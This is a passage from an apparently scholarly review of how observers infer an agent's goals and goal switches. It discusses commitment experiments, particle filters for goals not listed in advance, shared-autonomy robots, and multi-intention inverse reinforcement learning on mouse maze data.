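Agents may also differ in how far ahead they think. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer each agent's computational limits together with its goals. In one of their tasks, they infer a traveller's destination from a route.

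### Wrong goals, wrong plans and slips

Alanqary and colleagues kept this planner and added two other kinds of mistake. At each step, there is a small probability of an action mistake, in which the agent does something other than what it planned. A goal mistake happens when the agent confuses its goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to write "fiery" aims for "firey".

Goal mistakes have their own switch probability, ε. At each step, with probability ε, an agent with its original goal in mind replaces it with a corrupted version, and an agent with a corrupted goal in mind returns to the original. The goal behind the agent's actions therefore changes, as in the switching-goal model. But the observer is trying to infer the original goal, which stays the same throughout, just as a writer who misspells a word still wants to write that word.

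The first experiment used the maze with doors, keys and gems. Eighteen people, after exclusions, watched 16 paths and chose the most likely goal at several points. In one path, the agent used up a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, which put the gem permanently out of reach. People recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the door. In the noisy-agent model, the probability of the red gem fell at that moment and the probability of the yellow gem, which the agent could still reach, rose. Because this model assumes a planner that knows the best route to every goal and would never lock itself out, the failure counted as evidence that the agent wanted something else.

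In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one case the agent built "paer" and later corrected it to "pear". People favoured "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The noisy-agent model assigned a higher probability to words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

| | Gem maze | Spelling with blocks |
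|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the full model with people, all paths | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Where the full model fitted best | Bad plans | Misspelled goals |
| Where simpler models fitted slightly better | Slips | Bad plans and slips |

The full model had the highest overall correlation in both experiments, but models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on slips in the maze. In the spelling task, the noisy-agent model did well even on bad plans, probably because the agent only had to undo one or two moves. Random noise seems to approximate structured error adequately when the error is short.

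Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's parameters to maximise its correlation with the same judgments they used to evaluate it, which tends to help the model with the most parameters. To check for this, they compared the models across all the parameter settings they tried, and the full model did better than its rivals at most of them.

Participants also judged whether the agent had made a mistake on the last two paths they watched. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none. When there was one, 81% of participants noticed it in the maze and 70% in the spelling task. Participants correctly identified slips in the spelling task only 20% of the time. People can apparently infer the right goal from a flawed path without being able to say what went wrong.

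However, neither experiment included an agent that changed its mind, and the full model does not allow for a lasting goal switch. The results show that people make allowances for mistakes, but not how they would choose between a mistake and a switch. A combined model could distinguish the two by what the person does next. Someone who went home for their keys should soon return to the bus stop, but someone who decided not to travel should stay at home. While the person is still walking home, both explanations predict the same steps, so the observer has to rely on how common forgotten keys and changed plans are.

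### A person's usual way of moving

The models so far measure a detour against the most efficient route, but some people rarely take it. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose that observers compare an agent's movements with how that agent normally moves. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar movements and discounted them when judging its goal. In the second, people described what they saw in their own words. Whether they explained an unnecessary movement by a goal depended on how inefficient it was for that agent, not on how inefficient the path was in absolute terms. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger published only a short summary without effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how strong these tendencies are.

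An observer could allow for such differences by estimating a separate β for each agent from its earlier trips. But a habit is predictable, unlike the noise that a low β represents. Suppose a man always swings wide round lampposts. An observer who lowers β to explain this will treat all the man's movements as less informative, and so be slow to notice when he turns round. An observer who learns the habit can ignore the swerve at each lamppost and still respond quickly to a turn anywhere else.

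### Systems with no goals

A robot vacuum cleaner that turns left whenever it meets a wall moves steadily in one direction and then in another, as an agent that switches goals might. A model that contains only goals will still explain each turn by a goal or a change of goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare goal-based explanations with explanations that treat the system as a "device" that reacts to its immediate surroundings.

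In the grid, an agent has one of four coloured balloons as its goal and usually takes the best step towards it. A device has a table that lists a preferred response for each of 24 situations, which combine the six kinds of thing that can be in front of it with its four possible previous moves. The observer starts by giving "agent" and "device" equal probability, averages over all the possibilities within each class, and applies Bayes' rule. Each score is a negative log-likelihood, so a lower score means a better fit.

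| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.9 in the third row favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The fourth row also favours an agent, although the path is almost twice as long as necessary, because simple reactions explain the path even less well. Orseau and colleagues report that allowing the agent to switch goals made little difference for these paths. Switching therefore does not make the agent explanation viable for the object that follows walls, although it did for the object that changed balloons.

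The random path shows a weakness of the method. The observer ends up 92% sure that the object is a device, even though neither explanation fits the path well. This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the explanations it is given, and the device explanation fits slightly better.

The test also cannot show how a system works inside. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. An outside observer can predict its moves much more easily by assuming that its goal is to win than by listing its reactions, even though the network has no explicit plan.

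### A change of belief

A false belief can look more like a goal switch than noise or a bad plan does. Suppose a colleague walks towards room A, glances at her phone, turns round and goes to room B. She may have learned that her meeting is in room B, or she may have decided to skip the meeting and see a friend in room B instead. In both cases, every step is efficient and she has no reason to go back to room A.

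A model that infers beliefs as well as goals can use what the agent could see. If the colleague had turned round after reading a notice on the door of room A, an observer who could also read the notice would know what she had learned, but the observer cannot see what she learned from her phone.

Whether she has switched goals also depends on how the observer describes them. If the possible goals are the two rooms, she has switched in both cases. If they are "attend the meeting" and "see a friend", she has switched only if she skipped the meeting. The possible goals in the corridor and maze experiments are places, so both cases would be goal switches under these models.

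## Commitment and the timing of goal switches

Most people who change goals have a reason, as did the colleague who looked at her phone and turned round. They may have got what they came for, found the way blocked, discovered that the goal is harder to reach than they expected, or heard some news. The switching-goal model leaves these reasons out, because γ is the same after every step. An observer who can see a reason should be quicker to infer a switch just after it appears, and slower to infer one when nothing has happened.

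### A switch probability that depends on events

One way to represent this is to give each goal its own switch probability, which can change from step to step. If the agent is pursuing goal g after step t, let

γ_t(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = a + b × (added cost) − d × (progress) + e × (news).

Added cost is how much the cost of reaching g has risen since the last step, measured in steps. Progress is the fraction of the way to g that the agent has covered. News is 1 if the agent has just learned something that counts against g, and 0 otherwise. The constant a sets how often goals change for no visible reason. γ is 1 when the agent reaches g or g becomes unreachable.

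The forward recursion still works with γ_t(g) in place of γ, as long as the observer can see these quantities for every possible goal. If progress means the effort invested since the agent adopted the goal, the observer also has to track the time of adoption, as in Adams and MacKay's run-length method.

Suppose the agent in the corridor again takes three steps towards A and then two towards B. With progress and news left out, setting a = −3.9 and b = 0.65 makes γ 0.02 when nothing happens. Now suppose a slow gate comes down in front of A just after step 3, and waiting for it to open counts as six steps. For an agent that wants A, z then rises to 0 and γ jumps to 0.5. There is no other way to A, so an agent that still wants it keeps stepping towards it with probability 0.8.

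| Step | Direction | Probability of A, no gate | Probability of A, gate after step 3 | Probability of A, constant γ of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | towards A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 4 | towards B | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 5 | towards B | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Without the gate, the first step back looks like a slip. With it, the same step looks like a switch.

A gate that comes down after step 5 cannot explain a turn the agent has already made, so the probability of A stays at 0.57. But the gate makes the next step less informative about the agent's goal at step 5. A sixth step towards B would normally multiply the odds that the agent already wanted B at step 5 by 3.7. After the gate comes down, it multiplies them by only 1.6, because the agent may have switched goals when the gate came down.

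Obstacles can also change the best route. If A had a back entrance that the agent could reach only by going past B, the two steps towards B might begin a detour to A. The observer therefore has to recompute the planner's routes before deciding that the goal has changed.

### Progress makes people slower to switch

Experiments on long tasks suggest how progress and cost should enter the formula. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 people fill virtual fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. A net earned a reward only when it was full. It could hold only one kind of seafood, so people had to empty it to switch to another. The quantities on offer drifted from trial to trial and sometimes jumped.

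Some persistence is sensible in this task, because switching throws away progress. The researchers allowed for this by comparing people with a model that simulated future offers and chose whichever kind would fill the net fastest. People abandoned their goals less readily than the model did. This extra reluctance grew as the net filled, and it lowered their scores. In a separate group of 26 patients with brain damage, those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the vmPFC of the title) persisted less and scored better.

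Holton and colleagues distinguish "frustration", when the current goal loses value, from "temptation", when an alternative becomes more attractive. Both influenced people's choices less as the net filled, but the influence of temptation fell faster. A fixed deduction for progress does not capture this difference. If d is 2 and the agent is three quarters of the way to A, the gate raises γ to 0.18 instead of 0.5. The formula would also need a term for improvements in the alternatives, with a weight that shrinks faster than b as the agent advances. Someone who turns back near the end of a long walk is more likely to have run into trouble with the old goal than to have noticed a better one.

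In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed the penalty for switching. Participants collected sets of seven tokens and kept their tokens when they switched sets. In each block of 30 rounds, one set was easier to collect than the other two. Suppose the chance of a token is 80% for the easy set and 20% for the others. Finishing a hard set that already has five tokens takes ten more rounds on average, while collecting all seven tokens of the easy set takes about nine. With six tokens in the hard set, finishing it first is quicker.

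When people had made the most progress on a set other than the easy one, they chose that set more often than the easy set, whatever the difference in probabilities. They chose the easy set less often than did an agent that planned ahead to finish sets quickly. A model in which recent progress adds to a goal's value fitted their choices better than the alternatives. Fear of losing progress therefore cannot be the only reason people persist.

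### Commitment and desire

A person may keep pursuing a goal because she wants it very much or because she has decided on it. The philosopher Michael Bratman and his co-workers explain the second case by treating plans as partial commitments that constrain later reasoning, so that people do not have to decide everything afresh at every moment (*Proactive AI*, 2026). Cohen and Levesque formalized this idea for artificial agents, defining intention as "choice with commitment" (*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

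Their "persistent goal" is one that an agent keeps until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. In the formula, γ stays at 0 until then. The slow gate would not be enough to raise γ, because it makes A harder to achieve but not impossible. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops a graded version, in which a measure of intention stays high from some point on and falls sharply only when the agent believes the goal is complete or no longer feasible.

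Bratman's account is less strict. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, point out that a commitment can fail through weakness of will and a sensible agent revises its plans when new information arrives. On this view, commitment makes people less flexible than their desires alone would, but they can still switch goals. Commitment here means keeping to a chosen goal even when another has become equally or more attractive.

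A strong desire does not have this effect. An agent that badly wants either of two equally good meals will go to the nearer restaurant, and if something pushes it closer to the other one, it will go there instead. Making both meals ten times better would not change this, because the agent's earlier choice plays no part in its decision. Desires can also conflict. Someone may want both to lose weight and to eat a chocolate bar, but she cannot coherently intend both. And people intend to do things they do not want to do, such as exercise.

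### Two equally good destinations

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people behave like an agent with desires alone. Fifty students used arrow keys to steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The researchers asked them to take as few steps as possible, offered a bonus for efficiency and warned that each step had a 10% chance of making the figure drift to a nearby square instead. The instructions did not mention intentions.

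On the tenth and last trial, the program used the drift deliberately, pushing the figure one square the opposite way as soon as it first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. The original restaurant was now two steps further away than the alternative, but 35 of the 50 students (70%) still went there. A reward-maximizing planner, which counted both restaurants as rewards and chose its steps by the softmax rule, did so in none of 50 simulations. No student noticed anything unusual about the final push.

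This result could have a simpler explanation than commitment, since two extra steps is not many and someone whose move has just failed may press the same key again without thinking. The second experiment is harder to explain in this way. Twenty people came to crossroads where one path led to only one of two destinations and an equally short path kept both within reach. The planner was equally likely to take either path. People showed no clear preference at the start or after one step, but they took the path with one destination 65% of the time after two steps, 86% after four and 80% after six. Cheng and colleagues call this "self-binding", after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not go to the Sirens.

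In an online replication with 61 people, 64% of choices favoured the single destination when the crossroads came after four steps. When it came at the start, only 34% did, so people who had not had time to decide preferred to keep their options open. Both preferences disappeared in a second group, whose destinations were slightly further away so that either path could lead to either one. The walls were the same for both groups, so the shape of the crossroads cannot explain the result.

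The third experiment shows how strong the commitment was. Twenty people collected dots on a screen that always showed two. Whenever they reached one, the other stayed and a new one appeared. When the two were equally far away, people chose the old dot about 60% of the time and set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner. They still chose the old dot 17% of the time when it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4% of the time when it was five steps further away. The planner showed no such bias. Commitment therefore influenced people's choices when the distances were similar, but they usually took the nearer dot when the difference was large.

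### Company and age

People stick to their goals more firmly when someone else is around. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the deliberate push in four experiments with 50 people each.

| Situation | Went to the original destination after the push |
|---|---|
| Alone | 56% |
| With someone in the room reading a book | 86% |
| Beside a computer-controlled player presented as human | 88% |
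| Beside a human player | 92% |

The figure for people acting alone is lower than the 70% in the earlier study, so the strength of private commitment is uncertain. The effect of company is large and appears in all three social settings, but each comparison is between separately run experiments.

The experiment with the computer-controlled player also provides direct evidence that γ depends on events. Participants were told that it did not matter if both players went to the same place. When one player showed its destination before the other, participants stuck to their first destination in 97% of trials. When both players moved towards the same destination at the same moment, participants stuck to their first destination only 77% of the time. An event that an observer can see on the board therefore raises the implied chance of a switch from about 3% to 23%.

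Commitment to the old goal also varies with age. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave the dot-collecting task to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. The six-year-olds chose the old dot 56.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as adults, while the five-year-olds chose it 44.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the younger children preferred the new dot, but they may have had no preference, since the 95% confidence interval for their choices runs from 37% to 51% and so includes 50%.

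Children who stuck with old dots more often also did better on a test of proactive attention, which means keeping a goal in mind ahead of time instead of reacting to distractions (r = 0.40). Children under six may still commit to a goal when it is easy to keep in mind. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Chu and Schulz that required almost no planning. Children aged four to six chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and tended to stick with their choice even when it became the harder one.

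### What observers expect

In the switching-goal model, γ is how often the observer expects people to switch goals, which may differ from how often they actually do. Observers do at least distinguish wanting from deciding. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) give the example of Lisa, who sees that Brian is interested in marrying her and wonders whether he only wishes to propose or has decided to.

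The most direct evidence on expected commitment comes from a conference poster. *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants predicted the actions of someone with conflicting desires. They expected the person's plans to stay consistent with the person's intention, beyond what beliefs and desires alone would predict. An observer with this expectation should use a lower γ after a person has settled on a goal, but the published abstract contains no numbers to show how much lower.

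Infants also expected goals to persist in the experiments where a hand reached repeatedly for the same toy. *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* notes that this expectation depends on who is reaching and on whether the action looks intentional. Infants therefore seem to link the goal to a particular person. But someone who likes one toy best would also keep reaching for it, so these experiments cannot separate commitment from a lasting preference.

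Fogd, Sebanz and Kovács (2024), in *Flexible social monitoring as revealed by eye movements*, studied how quickly observers revise their view of another mind. Participants watched a partner, in fact a computer program, sort pictures by the colour of their frames. After a run of correct choices, the partner began to put one ambiguous shade in the wrong box. It took several such choices before participants started to look at that box in advance. About half of them could later sort items as the partner would. An observer with a low γ would respond similarly, treating the first surprise as a slip and several as a change. But participants were revising their view of how the partner saw a colour, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about goals.

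Mascaro and Kovács (2026), in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, tested a different expectation, that one person does not pursue contradictory goals at the same time. Nine-month-olds saw two gloved hands, but a screen hid whose they were. One hand collected three blocks and reached for a fourth, and the other hand grabbed its wrist. In a comparison film there was no fourth block, so the grab did not thwart an obvious goal. When the screen rose to show that both hands belonged to one person, infants looked for 14.6 seconds on average after the conflict over the block and 9.7 seconds after the comparison film. The difference appeared only in infants who saw the conflict first.

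This result concerns coherence and does not bear on goal switches. Mascaro and Kovács note that a person can aim for one thing and later for its opposite. The switching-goal model already assumes this kind of coherence, because it gives an agent exactly one goal at each step, however often that goal changes.

Their last study tested something closer to a change of mind. An adult pointed to one box to show 15-month-olds where a toy was, then said "Oh!" and pointed to another. Of 40 infants, 27 searched the second box first. When a different adult pointed the second time, only 16 did. The infants seem to have treated the second gesture as a correction when it came from the same person and as a disagreement when it came from someone else. But the adult who switched boxes could have had the same goal throughout, helping the infant find the toy, and changed only the message about where it was.

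None of these studies tested whether observers expect more switches when there is a reason for one. An experimenter could show people the same reversal with no gate, with a gate that comes down before the turn, and with a gate that comes down after it. If observers take reasons into account, they should infer a switch most often when the gate comes down before the turn.

### What a constant γ leaves out

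The switching-goal model accounts for some persistence because its agent pursues one goal at a time, whereas the reward-maximizing planner in the restaurant experiment weighed both destinations at every step. When γ is low, an agent in the switching-goal model would usually continue to the original restaurant after the deliberate push, as most people did, so the model describes the push trials better than the planner does.

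However, the model would predict the same persistence after a push of ten squares as after a push of one. It also spreads the probability of a switch evenly over the other goals, so it misses the advantage of a dot that was already on the screen. The model has no undecided state either. At the crossroads, an agent that wants A would take either path equally often, since both are equally short. If a person took the open path, an observer using the model could not infer from this that the person may still be undecided.

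Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, propose an agent that starts out undecided. At first it plans for the average of the two rewards. As it moves, it uses inverse planning to work out what an imagined observer would infer from its path. Once the observer's probabilities for A and B differ by more than 0.08, the agent picks one of the goals at random, in proportion to those probabilities. It then plans for the reward

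r = r_goal + α × P(next state | chosen goal) / Σ P(next state | goal),

where the sum runs over both goals. The second term favours states that the chosen goal would lead to and the other would not, so the agent avoids paths that leave both goals open. Because it picks its goal at random instead of always taking the likelier one, it can still switch after committing.

The model reproduced people's choices at the crossroads closely (r = 0.98), but the researchers fitted both the threshold and α to those choices, which came from only five conditions. The model's response to a push is a better test. When a push left the figure equally far from both destinations, the model returned to the original one 90% of the time, compared with 95% for people.

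The best defence of a constant γ is that observers often cannot see the reasons for a switch. Suppose that after each step there is a 1/6 chance, independent of everything else, that a slow gate comes down in front of whatever the agent is heading for. The agent switches goals with probability 0.5 when a gate comes down and 0.02 otherwise, which averages 1/6 × 0.5 + 5/6 × 0.02 = 0.1. For an observer who cannot see the gates, a constant γ of 0.1 gives exactly the right probabilities. Participants in the maze experiments also had little reason to expect a switch at one moment more than another, because the walls never moved and no new information arrived.

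The average is no longer exact when the hidden reasons depend on progress or tend to occur close together. Even when it is exact, an observer who can see the gate but uses the average ignores useful information. In the corridor, an observer using a constant γ infers a switch too slowly when the gate has come down and too quickly when there is no gate.

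## Goals that are not known in advance

The models so far assume that the observer knows every goal the agent might have. In the corridor the goals are A and B, and in the maze experiments participants could see all three destinations. An observer watching someone on a real street isn't given a list of that person's possible goals. If the person switches to a goal the observer hasn't listed, the model has to assign the new steps to a listed goal or treat them as noise.

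Both mistakes can happen on a single path. Suppose a side passage to a third goal, C, opens off the corridor one step towards B from the agent's starting point. The agent takes three steps towards A, turns, takes four steps towards B and then goes two steps into the passage. It steps towards its goal with probability 0.8, as before, and γ is 0.1. Where the passage meets the corridor, the agent takes each of the other two directions with probability 0.1.

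| Path so far | C missing from the list | C on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards A | A 0.95, B 0.05 | A 0.94, B 0.03, C 0.03 |
| Then four towards B | A 0.05, B 0.95 | A 0.03, B 0.48, C 0.48 |
| Then one into the passage | A 0.14, B 0.86 | A 0.02, B 0.11, C 0.87 |
| Then another | A 0.21, B 0.79 | A 0.02, B 0.04, C 0.94 |

If C is missing from the list of possible goals, the observer becomes almost certain that the goal is B as the agent walks back. The agent's steps into the passage are equally unlikely under A and B, so the observer treats them as noise and still gives B a probability of 0.79 when the agent is well on its way to C. An observer with C on the list recognises the new goal after the agent takes one step into the passage.

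Under either A or B, the two steps into the passage have a combined probability of only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. This is a warning sign that the closed list may be incomplete, but the final probabilities do not show it. The observer could add a catch-all goal, "somewhere else", that makes every direction equally likely and so gives the two steps a probability of 1/3 × 1/2, about eight times higher. That would reveal that the list is incomplete, but it would not predict where the agent is going.

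### Proposing goals from recent actions

A complete list of possible goals is often too long to use. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out that 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words, and that an observer would have to simulate a plan for each word to work out which one someone is building. They suggest that people think of goals that fit what the agent has just done, then use inverse planning to reject the ones that make no sense.

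Their model extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the particle filter that infers goals from imperfect plans. After each action, it does the following:

1. Propose N new words, usually by completing the tower that the agent has just added to. The proposals come from statistics about which letters tend to follow which in English.
2. For each new word, simulate how someone building it would have acted from the beginning, and give it a weight.
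3. Update the weights of the words proposed earlier.
4. Resample the whole collection down to N.

A new word g has the weight

P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g),

where Q(g) is the probability of proposing that word. Dividing by Q(g) corrects for the fact that some words come to mind more easily. If two words are equally plausible but the model proposes one of them ten times as often, each copy of that word gets a tenth of the weight.

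If someone puts an "i" on top of "nk", the model may propose "pink" as a goal. If the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", inverse planning lowers the weight of "pink", even though it is still a natural way to complete "ink", because someone spelling "pink" would not have covered the "p".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model with 100 people, who each watched towers being built in 8 of the 16 scenarios. Participants could guess any word of three to eight letters, enter as many guesses as they liked, and delete guesses. The researchers compared people's guesses with the model's, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

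| | Overlap with people's guesses | Probability given to the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals filtered by inverse planning (N = 2) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Proposals alone (N = 2) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| Inverse planning over every possible word | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.31 |

The differences in overlap are small, and the researchers chose the model's settings to match the same guesses. Even the best model falls short of the 0.44 overlap between one half of the participants and the other. Individual scenarios give clearer evidence that people use both steps. In one, the agent put an "m" on an "f", which made "make" and "fake" poor explanations and left "take". People's guesses reflected this, as did those of both models that use inverse planning, but the guesses of the model that only completes words did not.

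In another scenario the word was "chump", and the early moves suggested "jump" or "hump". Most people did not think of "chump" until the last step. The two-particle model was just as late, while the model that considered every word gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier. Like the observer in the corridor who had never heard of C, these people could not find the right goal by weighing the candidates carefully, because it was not among them.

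### Goals that a particle filter has lost

A particle filter can also lose a goal that was on its list from the start. Suppose an observer using the fixed-goal model has ten particles, five for A and five for B. After three steps towards A, the A particles have 64 times the weight of the B particles. If the filter then draws ten new particles in proportion to weight, there is an 86% chance that all ten will be for A. If that happens, B's probability becomes zero. Later steps towards B cannot raise it, because reweighting only multiplies the zero and resampling only copies the remaining particles. With 100 particles, the chance of losing B at this point is still 21%.

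Allowing goal switches helps the filter recover. If each particle changes its goal with probability 0.1 after every step, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten particles with goal A will change to B at the next step. But particles can only change to goals that the observer has listed. If the list omits C, the filter must also propose new goals to recover.

The word-guessing model proposes words after every action, so it can return to a word it has dropped. People seem to do this less readily. When early moves pointed to the wrong word, they kept their first guesses longer than the model did when it had many particles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may look for new hypotheses only when they need them.

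However, as in Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the agent in their model never switches goals, so the observer has to judge a newly proposed word against the whole path. If the observer in the corridor example first thinks of C when the agent enters the passage, they would have to count the agent's three steps towards A as evidence against C, at odds of 64 to 1, even if the agent wanted A when it took them.

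One remedy would be to let a particle hold a sequence of goals, such as A for three steps and C from then on. A newly proposed goal would then have to explain only the steps since the switch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a different remedy, a filter that selectively forgets old observations, as people may do. This would also reduce the penalty on C, but it would not represent a change of mind.

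### An assistant that revises its list

In "shared autonomy", a robot helps a person who is controlling it, for example by steering a robot arm with a joystick. The robot needs to handle goals that are not known in advance, but most such systems choose from a fixed list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a particle filter in which both the person's goal and the list of candidate goals can change over time.

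A large language model supplies the candidates. It receives a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals, and proposes goals such as "open the oven". The system groups proposals that mean the same thing and estimates how much of the range it has covered:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once) / (all proposals).

The system stops collecting goal proposals from the language model when coverage reaches 0.95, for example when only one of twenty proposals has no duplicate. A goal's initial weight depends on how often the model proposed it. The system then compares the person's joystick movements with the movements that would serve each goal, and raises the weights of goals whose movements point the same way as the person's.

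Two rules guard against overconfidence. The first caps each goal's weight at 0.95, so the odds on the leading goal never exceed 19 to 1, a limit like the one that γ sets in the switching-goal model. Under the second, the robot stops helping if the person's movements go against every candidate goal, and the language model uses this information in its next round of proposals. This rule is a practical version of the "somewhere else" goal. Even when the robot helps, its movements make up only a tenth of the combined command, so the person can always override it.

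Twelve people used the system for household tasks on a tabletop. On tasks for which the robot already had relevant skills, they succeeded more often and finished faster than with two other assistants. Users told the first, which used a pretrained robot model, their goal. The second inferred the goal and then took over completely. In an unfamiliar scene, all participants succeeded by their third attempt with the new system, compared with about 67% with the first assistant. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new system overall. The new system was no faster than steering the arm unaided and succeeded about as often, but people spent less time at the controls.

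The assistants also differed in how they moved and how they learned new skills, so the comparison does not isolate the value of a changing list. The study did not test changes of mind. Many of the changes the system anticipates are steps in a longer task, where the person has reached one subgoal and moved on to the next, such as opening the oven and then putting food in it.

Candidate goals can also come from conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method called GOOD, which adds and removes possible goals as a person talks. For each goal, it prompts a language model to play a user with that goal and estimates how likely that user would be to say what the real user said.

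### Learning the goals from behaviour

A language model can suggest goals in a kitchen because it was trained on text about kitchens. Someone studying mice in a maze has no such guide, and may not know what form a mouse's goals take. An exploring mouse, for example, has no single destination. Inverse reinforcement learning handles this by representing a goal as a reward function, which gives a number for how desirable each action is in each state. The observer then looks for the rewards that best explain the behaviour.

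With several intentions, there are K unknown reward functions, and each stretch of behaviour comes from a softmax planner that follows one of them. The observer must infer the reward functions and when each one applied. Some methods assume one intention per path. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this assumption but leaves the number of intentions open, and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) can assign a path to a new intention. Such methods can discover unlisted goals but cannot represent a switch partway along a path.

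*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, does allow switches within a path. Its recurrent network updates an internal summary of the path at every step and uses it to produce a weight f_k for each intention. The model then combines the weight with how well the intention explains the action:

P(intention k at step t) ∝ f_k × P(a_t | s_t, reward k).

Suppose the network gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3, and the corridor agent steps towards B. Multiplying each weight by the probability of that step under the goal gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for B, so the probability of B is 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63. In the switching-goal model, the weights would come from the previous step's probabilities and γ. In PRISM they can depend on anything earlier in the path, such as how many times the agent has run into a wall.

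At first the model knows neither the rewards nor the intentions, so it alternates between them, a method called expectation-maximization:

1. Start with arbitrary rewards and an untrained network.
2. Use the formula to calculate the probability of each intention at every step.
3. Train the network to predict these probabilities.
4. Re-estimate each reward function, counting every step in proportion to the probability that it belongs to that intention.
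5. Repeat from the second stage until the results settle down.

The fourth stage is fast because the problem splits exactly into separate problems, one for each intention, that can be solved directly. Fitting the mouse data took about 140 rounds and five minutes on a laptop.

### What PRISM found

The first test was a simulated 5-by-5 grid in which an agent headed for one corner but might give up and return to the start. Each collision with a barrier raised the probability of switching by 15 percentage points, up to 90%, and a switch reset the collision count, so switching was not memoryless. PRISM predicted held-out paths best, and its estimate of the agent's intention shifted as collisions accumulated. But a model with memoryless switching came close. PRISM's errors in recovering the value of each state were 2.40 for the original goal and 5.60 for giving up, against 2.51 and 6.12 for the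 memoryless model. A model with only one reward function did better than both on the original goal (2.06) but worse on giving up (6.74).

The mouse data came from ten thirsty mice that each spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. One end point supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM recovered one reward map that led to the water, one that led to the entrance and one that spread the mouse's movements around the edges of the maze. The researchers named these "water", "home" and "explore".

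They then applied PRISM to videos of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It divided the recordings into four phases, which the researchers identified as approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Most of these phases reflect subgoals rather than new final goals. A model that looks for stretches of behaviour with different rewards will find subgoals as readily as changes of final goal, and PRISM has no way to distinguish them.

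### Earlier models of the same mice

PRISM builds on three earlier models that researchers had fitted to data from the same maze experiment.

| Model | How the intention changes | What the change can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Several goals at once, whose strengths drift smoothly | Time since the start of the path |
| HIQL | Sudden switches | The present intention |
| SWIRL | Sudden switches | The present intention and location |
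| PRISM | Sudden switches | The whole path so far |

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow) introduces DIRL, which treats the reward at any moment as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps". A mouse can therefore mainly want water while also having a weaker desire to return home. The weights change gradually, on the assumption that thirst and fatigue do too.

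*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) argues that intentions change abruptly. Its model, HIQL, learns a separate switch probability for each ordered pair of intentions. For thirsty mice, the estimated probability of switching from seeking water to heading home was higher than the reverse. HIQL predicted the mice's behaviour better than DIRL, which is evidence for abrupt switches. However, some of the improvement may come from HIQL's different method of estimating rewards, because HIQL also did better in a simulation where both models had only one intention.

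SWIRL, the model in Ke, Wu and colleagues' *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), makes the probability of a switch depend on the animal's location. A mouse that has just reached the water, for example, is likely to want something else next. The model also makes the reward depend on the animal's previous location, since staying at an empty water port is worth little. Versions without these features often switched rapidly between goals, and labelled some stretches as water-seeking although the mouse never reached the water. In the full version, visits to the water consistently came near the end of a water-seeking stretch. This supports the idea that γ should depend on events, at least for mice.

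SWIRL can use only a few steps of history because it treats every combination of recent locations as a separate state. In a maze with 127 locations, a history of two locations has 16,129 possible combinations. PRISM's network avoids this problem. Its log-likelihood on held-out mouse paths was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms per step, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48 for the action the mouse took.

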